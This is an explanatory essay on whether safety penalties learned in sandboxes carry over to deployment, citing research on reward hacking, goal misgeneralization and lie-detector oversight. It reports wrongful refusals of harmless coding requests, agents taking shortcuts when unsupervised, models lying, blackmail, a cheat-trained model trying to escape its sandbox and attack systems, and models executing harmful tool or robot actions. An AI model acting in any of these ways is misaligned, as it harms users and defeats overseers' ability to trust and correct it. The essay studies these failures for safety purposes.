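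Suppose a harmful action gains the agent 0.4 in reward and the correct penalty for it is 1. The agent can take the action in 10,000 equally common places, and the learned penalty is correct in all but one, where it is zero. The agent would lose 0.6 by taking the action anywhere else, so it takes it only in the faulty place, where it gains 0.4. An agent that moved at random would spend one step in 10,000 there, but an agent that maximizes reward will go there whenever the gain exceeds the reward lost in getting there, and it will stay as long as it can. If the penalty in that place had been too high, the agent would have stayed away and done no damage.

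Errors that average out to zero can cause the same problem. Suppose that every harmful action has a gain of 0.4 and a correct penalty of 1, and that the learned penalties are normally distributed around 1 with a standard deviation of 0.2. Among 10 such actions, the lowest learned penalty is about 0.69 on average, which still outweighs the gain. Among 1,000, it is about 0.35, which is less than the gain, so the agent takes that action. A more capable agent can compare more options, so it is more likely to find one whose penalty is too low.

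In both examples, the agent's search for reward produced the distribution shift, and the world itself didn't change. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, studied a related effect, in which an algorithm changes the distribution of its own inputs. A program that recommends articles can change what its readers like, or drive some of them away, so it then serves a different population from the one it learned about. In a simulation of this problem, strong *meta-learners* (systems that train other learning systems) improved their scores by changing the users.

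Designers could let the agent optimize against the penalty in the sandbox, find where the penalty is too low, and correct it. This reduces $C$ for the policies that the agent tries there. It doesn't help with exploits that depend on something the sandbox lacks, or that only a later, more capable version of the agent would discover.

### Staying close to a trusted policy

Designers can also limit the shift directly. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, consider a *proxy* reward that correlates with the true reward in the situations that a base policy visits. In one of their simulations, a few self-driving cars help regulate traffic, and the proxy is the average speed of all vehicles. Under ordinary human driving, higher speeds go with shorter travel times. When the self-driving cars maximize the proxy, they block the on-ramps, so highway traffic speeds up but the cars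 on the ramps never arrive. Laidlaw and colleagues define *reward hacking* as maximizing a proxy in a way that earns less true reward than the base policy does.

For an agent with a learned penalty, the proxy is the task reward minus the learned penalty, and the true reward is the task reward minus the correct penalty. Let $\tilde G$ be the agent's gain in proxy reward over the base policy, measured in standard deviations, and $G$ its gain in true reward. If the correlation under the base policy is $r$, then

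$$G \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\Big(\tilde G - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\Big), \qquad \chi^2 = \sum_x \frac{\mu_\pi(x)^2}{\mu_{\text{base}}(x)} - 1$$

The quantity $\chi^2$ measures how much the agent's visits differ from the base policy's. It is zero when they match and infinite if the agent goes anywhere the base policy never goes.

A very high correlation does not guarantee much if the agent's behavior moves far enough from the base policy. In the earlier case, the base policy spends 0.0001 of its time where the penalty is too low by 1. If the proxy reward has a standard deviation of 1 and varies independently of the error, the correlation is about 0.99995. For an agent that spends half its time where the penalty is too low, $\chi^2$ is at least 2,499, so the square-root term in the bound is at least 0.5. The agent's proxy reward then has to rise by more than half a standard deviation before the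 theorem guarantees any improvement in the true reward. If the agent instead raises its share of time there from 0.0001 to 0.001 and otherwise behaves as before, the term is only 0.0009.

Laidlaw and colleagues therefore subtract a multiple of $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ from the agent's objective during training, a form of *regularization*. They estimate $\chi^2$ from the outputs of a second network, which learns to distinguish the agent's visits from the base policy's. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, in thousands for traffic and blood glucose. Higher numbers are better.

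| Simulation | Base policy | Proxy alone | Proxy with $\chi^2$ regularization | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Blood glucose control | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Watering tomatoes in a grid world | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Regularization prevented reward hacking in all four cases, though it missed most of the possible gain in the pandemic simulation. These results use the best coefficient for each case. A designer who couldn't measure the true reward would have to choose the coefficient some other way.

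The comparison should cover the situations the agent reaches as well as the actions it chooses in each one. In the glucose simulation, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step than the base policy left the patient with glucose levels far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues proved that almost no penalty based only on differences in actions can guarantee an improvement in true reward. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on their framework.

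The guarantee is relative to the base policy, so that policy has to be acceptable already. An agent's warm-up is often random exploration, and an agent moving at random in a room full of vases could break many of them, so a guarantee of doing no worse offers little protection. A record of careful human work would make a better base policy, but the agent could then do little that people had not done. The correlation is also hard to establish in a sandbox. If designers checked the penalty in 1,000 randomly chosen situations, they would miss the faulty one about 90% of the time.

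### A penalty that outranks the task

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gives bounds for an agent whose learned objective includes a low-impact term. A *corrigible* agent accepts correction and shutdown. Nayebi's agent maximizes a weighted sum of five terms that reward, in order of weight, waiting for human approval, keeping the off-switch working, telling the truth, having low impact and doing the task. The low-impact term is a version of AUP for agents that see only part of their surroundings.

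The low-impact term has enough weight that no possible task reward can make up for a violation. For example, if the smallest nonzero impact penalty is 0.1 and the task reward lies between −1 and 1, the low-impact term must have more than 20 times the weight of the task reward. Under the ordinary impact-penalty formula, a large enough task reward always outweighs the penalty.

In a single round, the agent fails if it acts or shuts down without waiting for approval, lies, or has any impact. Nayebi proved that

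$$\Pr(\text{failure}) \;\le\; \Big(\frac{1}{\Delta_1}+\frac{1}{\Delta_2}+\frac{1}{\Delta_3}\Big)\big(\varepsilon_{\text{ctrl}} + 4\,\varepsilon_{\text{model}}\big)$$

where $\varepsilon_{\text{ctrl}}$ is the agent's shortfall from perfect planning and $\varepsilon_{\text{model}}$ the error in its learned objective. The margins $\Delta_1$, $\Delta_2$ and $\Delta_3$ measure how far waiting, honesty and low impact outweigh everything below them. If each margin is 1 and the agent plans perfectly, an error of 0.001 limits the probability of failure to 1.2%.

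Defenders of learned penalties need a result like this, in which small errors lead to proportionally small risks. But the theorem uses the largest error over all possible histories, although the paper's abstract describes it as a mean-squared error. In the example with one faulty situation, the mean-squared error is 0.0001, while the largest error is 1 even before weighting. The theorem's upper bound on the probability of failure is then above 12, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1. Developers can measure average error in a sandbox, but they can't use it to establish the largest error over situations the sandbox doesn't contain.

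The bound for many rounds is weaker still. It includes a factor of $1 + \gamma^{-1} + \dots + \gamma^{-(T-1)}$ for $T$ rounds, which is about 73,000 for ten rounds with a discount factor of 0.3. Unless designers also clip the rewards, the proof requires a discount factor below one third, so the agent would give very little weight to anything more than a few steps ahead. The further claim that people benefit overall in the long run holds only if the agent's worst expected task reward in any round without a failure is at least the maximum possible reward, and even then the stated condition allows no learning error.

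Nayebi presents the theorems as reducing corrigibility to the ordinary machine-learning problem of estimating each term accurately, with data coverage and generalization still to be solved. He also proved that no procedure, including any sandbox, can decide for every agent and environment whether the agent will ever do something catastrophic. Such a procedure could also decide whether an arbitrary program ever stops, which is impossible (the halting problem). He argues that checking a fixed number of steps is tractable, but such a check takes a description of the environment as input, so an error in the description can make the result wrong.

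### Robustness and causal models

The bounds so far concern how often an agent meets each situation. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, asked what an agent has to know if the environment itself changes. A *causal model* represents which parts of the environment affect which others, so an agent can use it to predict what happens when someone changes one of them. Suppose a machine replaces broken vases in the sandbox. An agent with a causal model can work out that broken vases will stay broken without the machine, and recalculate its penalty. It couldn't predict this if it knew only how often vases come back.

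An agent's *regret* is its shortfall from the best possible policy. Richens and Everitt proved that if regret stays small under every change in a large class, anyone who knew the agent's policies for all those changes could reconstruct an approximate causal model of the environment. They also proved that an approximate causal model is enough to find policies with low regret, and that the regret grows in proportion to the model's error when that error is small. The class consists of *local interventions*, which alter a variable without reference to the others (for example, forcing a machine to stay off), and random mixtures of them.

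Both sides can use this result. It shows that a learned safeguard can keep working after a change that its training never included, provided the agent understands the mechanism. It also shows that low error in training is not enough to ensure robustness in general. If a warning light came on in the sandbox whenever the machine was running, the data would fit "the light brings back vases" as well as "the machine brings back vases". As with the blue and fragile objects, more observation would not show which explanation was right, but designers could find out by switching the light and the machine separately.

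The proof that robust agents need causal models has a limit that matters for side effects, because it assumes that the agent's decision cannot affect the parts of the environment that determine its utility. A doctor who only classifies patients by risk meets this condition, but a robot that can break vases doesn't. Richens and Everitt expected that they could drop the condition, and *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a later paper whose title states the result "even under mediation", meaning when decisions do affect the environment.

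The proof that a causal model is enough also assumes that the agent knows what has changed. An agent that understood the vase machine perfectly would still rush past the vase if nobody told it that the machine was gone. The proof also doesn't cover changes that add new variables, which is how Armstrong's worst cases of splintering begin. A penalty that only has to work when furniture is rearranged needs much less than a full causal model, so the theorem doesn't rule out the modest transfer seen in SafeLife.

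### When the world changes after training

An agent that keeps learning after deployment might correct its penalty when the world changes. However, Kummerfeld and Danks (2013) proved in *Model Change and Methodological Virtues in Scientific Inference* that such an agent cannot have every property a designer would want. They were writing about science, where something outside a model can make it stop being correct. For example, a model in which a light switch controls the lights is correct only until the power fails.

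An estimation method is *consistent* if its estimates converge on the truth given endless data from a stable world. It is *diligent* if, after the world changes, it has a fair chance of being close to the new truth within some fixed number of observations, however much data it saw before. No method is both, except in special cases where a few observations can prove that a change has happened.

Suppose a caretaker replaces 90% of broken vases in the sandbox and 10% in the real room. If an agent estimates the replacement rate by averaging all its observations, and it saw 10,000 broken vases in the sandbox, it has to see another 10,000 in the room before its estimate falls to 50%. An agent that averages only its last 100 observations has an estimate near 10% after seeing 100 broken vases in the room. But if the replacement rate stays the same, the second agent's estimate keeps varying by about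 three percentage points, while the first agent's is consistent, meaning it converges to the true rate.

Convergence in a stable world conflicts with a fast response to change because the observations that follow a change could also have occurred by chance in the old world. A method that converges must give such runs of observations less and less weight as its data accumulate, so it responds slowly when a run marks the start of a real change. Turner and colleagues' proof that AUP's penalty converges is a guarantee for a stable world. If the learning rate shrinks over time, as such proofs usually require, a longer warm-up in a sandbox that doesn't match deployment makes the penalty harder to correct later.

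Kummerfeld and Danks illustrate the harm with the Canadian cod fishery. Scientists estimated the number of fish from how much fishermen caught for a given effort, and assumed that the relation between the two was fixed. The estimates were accurate from 1962 to 1974. Then fishermen acquired better technology and knowledge, and the shrinking cod population gathered in dense pockets, so catches stayed high while the fish disappeared. Scientific surveys gave much lower figures, but the scientists averaged the two estimates. The fishery collapsed in 1992. Fishing had helped to change the relation that the catch limits depended on, much as an agent's search for reward can lead it into situations where its penalty is wrong.

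The theorem does not apply if the agent expands its model to include whatever changed, such as the caretaker, but someone has to identify the missing factor and collect data on it. Otherwise, Kummerfeld and Danks suggest weighing the consequences of missing a change against those of a false alarm. For a safety penalty, missing a change is usually worse, which favors the diligent method.

Designers can stage changes in a sandbox and test how quickly a method responds. An agent can reduce gaps in coverage by asking for help in unfamiliar situations, but after such a change, every situation may still look familiar.

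## What happened when trained agents met unseen environments

The theorems don't establish how large a penalty's errors are in practice. Researchers can measure them by training an agent in one setting and testing it in another. Learned safeguards still worked after the mild changes in the SafeLife and SQRL experiments. Results were often much worse in other tests, which changed something that had stayed fixed throughout training.

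### Lava bridges and moved coins

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), a set of small test environments, includes an early example of trained agents meeting an unseen environment. An agent has to reach a goal without falling into a lake of lava. It earns 50 points for arriving and loses one for every step, and an episode lasts at most 100 steps. The agent trains on a single map for a million steps, then moves to a map where the bridge across the lava is one cell higher or lower. Agents trained with two standard learning algorithms, Rainbow and A2C, averaged −72.5 and −78.5 points on the new map. Some ran straight at the lava, and others walked into the same wall for the whole episode.

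This shows that training on one map is not enough, which few people would dispute. An agent trained on a single map can memorize a route and ignore where the lava is. Leike and colleagues pointed out that training on many versions of the map would have made the test much easier.

In another environment in the set, the agent loses 30 points for taking a shortcut, but only when a supervisor is present, which the agent can observe. Both algorithms learned when the penalty applied and took the shortcut whenever the supervisor was away. An agent could similarly learn when its impact penalty applies if only some of its training environments include the penalty.

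Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019), in *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, varied the number of maps on which they trained agents. Each map was a grid of 25 cells with one goal and one lava cell, and the rules were the same on every map. Agents that performed perfectly on their training maps could still walk into lava on new ones. An ordinary Q-learning agent did so even after training on 1,000 maps.

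Two additions reduced these failures significantly. The first was an ensemble of nine networks. The agent averaged their value estimates, so the other eight could outweigh one network's mistake. The second was a *blocker*, a classifier that learned from the training runs which moves ended in lava. It blocked any move it rated too dangerous, and the agent tried its next best option. With more than 100 training maps, however, the agent with a blocker reached the goal less often than the agent without one, possibly because the blocker rejected too many safe moves.

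Ensembles did not significantly reduce failures in a simplified version of CoinRun where lava was the only hazard. Kenton and colleagues did not report results for a blocker there. They suspect that timing explains the difference from the grid, where a dangerous move leads to lava on the next step. An agent that jumps badly in CoinRun lands in the lava several steps later and can't avoid the lava once it is in the air.

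Disagreement among the five networks in the CoinRun ensemble helped predict falls. It helped most when the agents had trained on only 10 levels and the fall was one step away, but by then the agents were already in the air. It helped less in predicting falls ten steps ahead, when a warning would be more useful. These results support asking for help only where a person or another system can still intervene at the last moment.

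The agents in these experiments failed because they were not good enough at avoiding lava. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) showed that an agent can also keep its skills in a new environment but use them to pursue the wrong goal. One example is the CoinRun agent that ran past the coin. In another, an agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze. When the maze contained a red line and a yellow gem instead, the agent went to the gem 89% of the time. Color and shape had always gone together in training, as blue and fragile had in the earlier example, and the agent generalized by color.

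The reward in these experiments was correct, but the agents still learned the wrong goal. An agent could misgeneralize a correct impact penalty in the same way. If every vase in the sandbox stood on a table, the agent might learn to keep away from tables and then break a vase on the floor. When designers train an agent with a penalty and then deploy the finished policy, both the penalty and the agent's response to it therefore have to generalize. If the agent still calculates the penalty before each action after deployment, only the penalty has to generalize.

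Langosco and colleagues also found that the part of the network that chose actions and the part that estimated values had learned different goals. In CoinRun, the value estimates depended on location, while the part that chose actions had learned to move right. AUP and similar measures calculate penalties from value estimates, so an agent's behavior in tests may reveal little about errors in its penalty.

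Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved results. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of a level generalized to coins anywhere in the level. In one of the mazes, though, the agent kept relying on location until the training region was quite large. CoinRun's levels already varied in layout, but that had not helped, because the coin's position had to vary. The researchers knew this because they had chosen coin position for the test, whereas designers of a real sandbox would have to guess which features to vary.

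### From game agents to language models

Most of the evidence from 2025 and 2026 comes from tests of learned safety behavior in language models, mainly refusing harmful requests, and does not test impact penalties. Refusing requires judging a request, while an impact penalty compares the results of an action with a baseline, but both depend on a limited set of training examples and have to work in situations those examples did not include. The tests therefore show how a learned safeguard can fail in new situations, but they can't provide failure rates for AUP or relative reachability.

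### Refusing in chat and complying in action

In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested whether models that refuse a harmful request in chat also refuse to carry it out. They wrote 384 harmful requests about finance, healthcare, education and law, each in three versions. The first was an ordinary chat message, the second gave the model tools, such as ones to transfer money or change a student's grade, and the third added pressure to comply. A program checked every tool call for 20 forbidden actions, such as skipping a required approval.

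The table shows the results without added pressure. The last three columns give the share of requests refused in chat that led to unsafe tool calls. The "overall" column also includes instructions that encouraged the model to use tools.

| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe calls, overall | Unsafe calls, neutral instructions | Unsafe calls, safety reminders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 63% | 39% |
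| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 25% | 23% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 37% | 11% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 13% | 25% | 3% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 8% | 4% |

Qwen3-14B refused about 289 of the 384 requests in chat, then made unsafe tool calls for about 150 of those. The low figure for Command R is misleading because the model called a tool for only 11% of the harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe.

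Some of the gap may come from wording, since only the tool versions named specific tools. The five models are also far less capable than the frontier models of 2026. Safety reminders reduced the gap, from 25% to 3% for Gemma, which suggests that some models had a safeguard that the tool prompts did not trigger.

Gupta and colleagues looked for the cause inside the models and found a *refusal direction* in each, a pattern of internal activity that separates harmful requests from benign ones. In four of the five models, this activity was weaker when tools were available, and weaker activity predicted unsafe calls in all five. Restoring it to its chat level prevented only a minority of unsafe calls in most models, mainly by making the models stop calling tools. Amplifying it enough to prevent nearly all unsafe calls also suppressed harmless tool use or degraded the output. Raising AUP's coefficient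 involves a similar trade-off.

Frontier models also refuse dangerous tasks far less often when they control a robot than when they answer in text. In *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on five such tasks. The models refused 73% of the time when a user asked for step-by-step instructions in text, but 19% of the time when they controlled a simulated two-armed robot using camera images. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol refused every text request but did not refuse in any of its trials on a real robot.

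Three of the tasks resemble side effects more closely than most harmful requests do. "Put the can on the burner" sounds harmless, but the can holds compressed air and may explode. The other two were to put a power bank in water and a screwdriver in a toaster. When the models planned these tasks in text with a list of the objects, they refused 172 of 210 times. When they had the same list and controlled the simulated robot, they never refused, so missing information about the objects does not explain the gap.

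On the real robot, GPT-6 Sol never recognized a baby doll it was about to stab. Claude Fable 5.1 read the labels on containers of ammonia and bleach in 21 of 22 trials, but still tried to mix them in 18 of those 21. In 174 runs, a model complied with the burner task without mentioning pressure, explosion or flammability, although the same models cited these dangers in text. An impact penalty could also fail here, because an agent that does not predict the explosion would not predict its impact.

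Moving from simulation to a physical robot changed refusal rates much less than moving from text to control. Six models refused in 18% of 612 physical trials, compared with 19% in simulation. Three models that controlled the robot's joints directly refused somewhat more often on the physical robot (41%) than in simulation (31%). A sandbox with the right interface would therefore have predicted the models' behavior fairly well, unlike a chat test. The samples were small and each task had only one wording. Sun and colleagues also note that models may refuse more when they recognize a test, so refusal could be rarer in ordinary use.

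An AUP penalty would not automatically carry over to a new action interface. Its Q-functions take the agent's actions as input, so an agent that switches from typing commands to moving joints would have to relearn those functions.

### Refusals tied to surface features

*Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi et al., 2026) traces some failures to the training data. Developers turn a raw language model into an assistant by training it on many datasets, each meant to teach a particular behavior. The model can also learn accidental patterns in these datasets, such as vocabulary or formatting.

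The clearest case is Tülu 3, an open model whose developers released all its training data. One dataset of about 11,000 prompts taught the model to correct users' mistakes. About 250 of these prompts asked questions based on false claims about inventions, such as when James Watt invented the airplane. Tülu 3 learned to reject true claims in the same format, such as that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. Murray and colleagues then trained versions of the model on different data. Removing the questions about false claims or adding questions about real inventions reduced the error, and every version still rejected more than 90% of false claims.

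The intended rule was to reject false claims, but the same examples also fit the rule "reject claims in this format." Questions about real inventions showed which rule had been learned, just as a green wine glass would show whether an agent was responding to color or fragility. This supports the view that designers can repair a learned safeguard if they can find out which accidental pattern it follows.

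Models trained to refuse harmful requests can also learn accidental patterns that make them refuse harmless ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused an ordinary programming request for a function called "purchaseVoucher", calling it extremely dangerous. Murray and colleagues think the financial vocabulary triggered the refusal. They also built a program that searches for prompts that cause such errors. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrongly refused all 75 of the prompts the program found for it, while Claude Opus 4.5 wrongly refused about one of the 75. The program keeps the prompts that work best, so these figures don't measure everyday error rates.

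Wrongful refusals make a model less useful but cause little direct harm. Murray and colleagues did not look for the opposite error, in which a model complies with a harmful request because the request lacks the usual vocabulary. A model that relies on vocabulary could make both errors. They also tested only single replies, so their results don't show how these patterns affect an agent over a long task.

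### A lie detector as a learned penalty

Among these experiments, the closest counterpart to a learned impact penalty is a lie detector that lowers a model's reward. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) studied this method at the research organization FAR.AI in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*. They first trained the detector on labeled examples to recognize lies from a model's internal activity, which corresponds to the warm-up phase. The detector then helped score pairs of answers, one honest and one deceptive, and the model learned from the scores.

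An honest answer scores 1. A lie that the detector misses scores 2, because the method assumes that a careless rater would prefer it, and a lie that the detector catches scores −1. In a cheaper version called SOLiD-Defer, honest answers that the detector flags by mistake also score −1. If the honest answer scores $R_t$ and the lie scores $R_d$, the honest answer wins the comparison with probability

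$$P(\text{honest wins}) = \frac{e^{R_t}}{e^{R_t} + e^{R_d}}$$

With a detector that caught 99% of lies, 34% of a 1-billion-parameter model's answers after training were undetected lies, compared with 14% for a 405-billion-parameter model. Larger models also lied less before the final stage of training, which explains part of the difference.

Detectors made many more false alarms when their training data differed from the answers they later judged. One detector was trained on answers written by people and other AI models, then judged an 8-billion-parameter model's own answers. At high detection rates, it flagged more than half of the honest ones. For Qwen models, detectors trained on a different dataset flagged over 30% of honest answers while catching 90% of lies.

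Models trained with a mismatched detector often lied about as rarely as the others. This was true even of SOLiD-Defer in a test where the detector flagged up to half of the honest answers. The formula suggests this is because random false alarms weaken the preference for honest answers but don't reverse it. The honest answer wins about 87% of comparisons if the detector catches 99% of lies and never flags an honest answer, and about 69% if it also flags half of the honest answers at random. But if the detector misses the lie and flags the honest answer, the lie wins 95% of the time.

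Hollinsworth and colleagues compared detectors at fixed detection rates, so weaker detectors produced more false alarms. Without labeled lies from the new setting, a designer could not fix the detection rate there, and the detector might miss lies instead. *Did you lie?* (2026) reports that detectors can do substantially worse on lies that models learned to tell in training than on lies that a prompt requested. Hollinsworth and colleagues concluded that a detector's training data must cover the data it is later used on. The bound on a penalty's error in use requires the same coverage.

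### Safety training that did carry over

Some safety training has worked outside the setting where models learned it. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) describes MOSAIC, a method that trains tool-using agents to make explicit safety decisions. The agents learn from comparisons between complete sequences of actions, so the training covers what an agent does as well as what it writes. On benchmarks that differed from the training data, MOSAIC reduced harmful behavior by up to 50%, and performance on harmless tasks stayed the same or improved. This is good evidence of transfer, although about half of the harmful behavior remained even in the best case.

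*Beyond Task Completion* (2026) reviews related methods, including one that trains agents in sandboxed tool environments to carry out harmless requests, refuse malicious ones and ask the user to confirm sensitive actions. It notes that these methods mostly apply to agents whose tools have explicit names and arguments. An agent that operates a computer by clicking on the screen has no such labels for its actions, so a click that deletes a file may look like any other.

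*Teaching Claude why*, by the AI company Anthropic, reports that training a model on prompts very similar to an evaluation greatly reduced how often it resorted to blackmail but did not improve its results on a separate assessment. Anthropic considers such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much in general. Designers who keep adjusting an impact penalty until an agent passes their sandbox tests could run into the same problem.

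Other training at Anthropic did generalize. Training Claude on documents about the principles it should follow, and on stories about AIs that behave admirably, improved its behavior on tests that looked nothing like the training material. Demonstrations of good behavior were often not enough, and the best results came from also teaching the model to explain the reasons for that behavior.

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, trained models on documents about the rules they should follow, before the usual training in good behavior. Models trained on different documents could end up with different values even when their later training was identical. In Armstrong's terms, the later examples had more than one natural extension, and the documents influenced which one the model learned. The method also substantially reduced misaligned behavior in agentic tests.

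OpenAI had less success with a related approach. Its *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that training on documents about aligned behavior helped on tests close to the training data, but the effect weakened as the tests became less similar to that data. In agentic tests, the model was indistinguishable from one without this training. OpenAI describes these results as early. The documents, training and tests differ from those in Anthropic's work, so it is unclear why one approach generalized and the other did not.

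Syntactic penalties such as AUP have no direct equivalent to explaining reasons. If explaining reasons made Anthropic's training generalize, that favors Armstrong's semantic penalties over syntactic ones, although none of these experiments compared the two.

### An experiment that would settle the question

None of these experiments trains an impact penalty in a sandbox and measures how much of its protection survives each kind of change. Researchers could do this with a software agent that performs office tasks on a simulated company computer, such as freeing up disk space or merging customer lists. They would compare an agent without a penalty, an agent with a penalty learned in the sandbox, and an agent with a penalty learned in a harmless copy of the deployment environment. If $D_0$, $D_S$ and $D_D$ are the numbers of files that these three agents permanently destroy per 100 tasks, the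 share of protection that carries over is

$$\frac{D_0 - D_S}{D_0 - D_D}$$

Suppose the agent without a penalty destroys 20 files and the agent that learned its penalty in the copy destroys 2. About 83% of the protection has carried over if the agent with the sandbox penalty destroys 5 files, but only about 6% if it destroys 19.

The researchers would change one thing at a time:

| Change | In the sandbox | In deployment |
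|---|---|---|
| Layout | One set of folders and files | New folders and files |
| Features | Important files are always in a folder called "Finance" | Important files can be anywhere |
| Dynamics | A backup restores deleted files every night | Deleted files are gone for good |
| Interface | Typed commands | Mouse clicks |

Someone other than the sandbox's designers should choose the details of each change, so that the designers can't prepare for them. The researchers would also count completed tasks, because an agent could avoid doing damage by doing nothing. Each agent would run in two versions, one that calculates its penalty before every action and one that only follows the policy it learned in training. If only the second version failed, the penalty would have generalized, but the agent's response to it would not have.

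If most of the protection held under all four changes, designers would have good reason to rely on sandbox training. If it held only when the layout changed, the evidence would support using learned penalties only in familiar surroundings. If it failed even in new layouts, Schimpf and Fluri would be right that a penalty with a warm-up phase is not ready for deployment.

The experiment could settle the question for ordinary damage but not for rare catastrophes. If an agent completed 3,000 independent tasks without a catastrophe, researchers could be 95% confident that the rate under those conditions was below about 1 in 1,000. That bound may be low enough for an assistant whose worst mistake is deleting a folder, but not for an agent that will perform millions of tasks and could do irreparable damage.

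## How close a sandbox can come to deployment

When a safeguard fails because something stayed fixed throughout training, designers can make the sandbox more realistic or more varied. They can also leave it visibly artificial and tell the agent that it is in a simulator. All of these approaches deliberately keep one difference from the world, which is that mistakes in the sandbox are supposed to do no harm.

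### Adding realism

A simulation can be realistic enough for a particular purpose. In the robot tests described earlier, models refused dangerous tasks about as often in simulation as on a physical robot. But the researchers knew what they wanted to predict and could compare the simulation with the robot. Designers of an impact penalty often have to rely on the sandbox before they can compare it with deployment.

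*Escape from model-land* (Thompson and Smith, 2019) describes what can go wrong when people rely on simulations. *Model-land* is a hypothetical world in which simulations are perfect, so an outcome that occurs in 1% of simulated runs has a 1% chance of happening. The paper's examples come from fields such as weather, energy and economics, but a designer who takes an agent's accident rate in a sandbox as its rate in the world also assumes that the simulation is perfect.

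The gap between a simulation and reality can be large. Climate models produced a 90% confidence interval for the global average temperature in 2100. In their assessment for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, experts judged that the actual temperature had only about a two-thirds chance of falling within it.

Part of this gap comes from what Thompson and Smith call *Big Surprises*, important events that a simulation cannot produce at all. For an agent trained where broken vases reappear, a vase that stays broken is a Big Surprise. Suppose sandbox tests indicate a 1% chance of serious damage, but experts think there is a 10% chance that the sandbox omits something important, in which case the chance of damage is 50%. The overall chance is then $0.9 \times 1\% + 0.1 \times 50\% = 5.9\%$. Making the agent ten times safer in the sandbox reduces this only to about 5.1%.

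More detail does not always make a simulation more accurate, either. In a chaotic system, a small error in the starting conditions grows into a large error in the forecast (the butterfly effect). Forecasters deal with this by running the simulation from many slightly different starting points. A small error in the equations can also grow, which Thompson and Smith call the *Hawkmoth Effect*. Varying the starting points doesn't correct this error, because every run uses the same wrong equations. Thompson and Smith add that each new detail interacts with the rest of a complex model and makes it harder to calibrate, so extra detail can make the model less accurate.

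This objection is strongest where a penalty depends on long predictions about a chaotic system, such as an inaction rollout for an agent that trades on a stock market. It is weak for a folder of files. If a sandbox restores deleted files every night and the real computer doesn't, turning off the nightly restore makes the sandbox more accurate.

Thompson and Smith describe two ways out of model-land. For "weather-like" tasks, forecasters can repeatedly compare predictions with new outcomes. For "climate-like" tasks, where the outcome comes too late to help, they need experts to judge how far the model can be trusted and how likely a Big Surprise is. Designers can measure how well a sandbox predicts ordinary damage, such as broken crockery or lost files, because such damage is weather-like. A catastrophe that has never happened is climate-like, so they need expert judgment, which work inside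 the sandbox cannot replace.

### Adding variety

Designers can train an agent in many versions of a sandbox, a method roboticists call *domain randomization*. They randomly vary properties such as friction, mass and lighting between episodes, so that a policy has to work across the whole range. The simulator doesn't have to match the real robot's conditions exactly, as long as the real conditions fall within that range.

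Training the AUP agent in varied rooms can teach it to avoid the vase even if vases stay broken in only a minority of those rooms. The agent gains 0.4 by breaking the vase, and its penalty is 0.18 where vases reappear and 1.8 where they stay broken. Suppose vases stay broken in a share $p$ of the training rooms, and the agent learns one average penalty for all rooms. The penalty is then $0.18 + 1.62p$, which exceeds 0.4 once $p$ is above about 14%. The designers then don't need to know which kind of room the agent will enter, but the agent will also walk around vases that would have reappeared, which is unnecessary.

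However, they have to think of varying the feature that matters, as with the coin's position in CoinRun. If they randomize only the size of the room, the color of the walls and the friction of the floor, the penalty stays at 0.18.

*Broadening the training set for alignment* uses forks to illustrate the limits of varied training data. A network trained on forks with three and five tines has a good chance of recognizing one with four, because the training examples surround it. A fork with six tines is outside the training range for number of tines, even if its material and shape are familiar. The essay argues that broader training would also help with alignment, but that it is unclear how much.

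Thompson and Smith's criticism of forecasters who combine several models also applies to sandboxes. Starting conditions are a finite list of numbers, so a forecaster can try values close to the measured ones. But there are uncountably many possible model structures, and it is not clear why a few of them should represent the probabilities of real outcomes. Similarly, an engineer can sample a floor's friction from a range, but has no range to sample for whatever the simulator leaves out.

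Some recent evidence suggests that variety in training helps language models. Anthropic found that adding more alignment environments to its reinforcement learning reduced *biased reasoning* on a held-out evaluation. Biased reasoning here means that a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies its actions.

A larger collection of environments also contains more faulty ones. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), by spring 2026 the company was producing training environments faster than it could check them. It froze changes for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems including broken tasks and rewards a model could earn by cheating.

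Anthropic then deliberately trained a model on 80 environments in which cheating was possible. In simulated tests, this model tried to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems, while Anthropic's released models did not misbehave as much. The faults were far more concentrated than in ordinary training, but the experiment still shows that an agent can carry lessons from a defective sandbox into quite different tasks, as the vase agent carried its false belief into the real room.

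### Training the agent like a pilot

Some researchers have suggested making a virtual environment so detailed that an AI can't distinguish it from the real world. Armstrong is wary of any method that depends on fooling the AI, and he also thinks the deception is unnecessary. Pilots learn in flight simulators without believing that they are in the air, and even a crude simulator can teach some skills and procedures, although skills that rely on physical instinct need more realism.

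He proposed that an agent should build one model of the simulator and another of the world. Designers would then motivate it to find the closest match between the two models, based on the models' features and how those features connect and vary. The agent would use this match to apply what it had learned in the simulator to the world.

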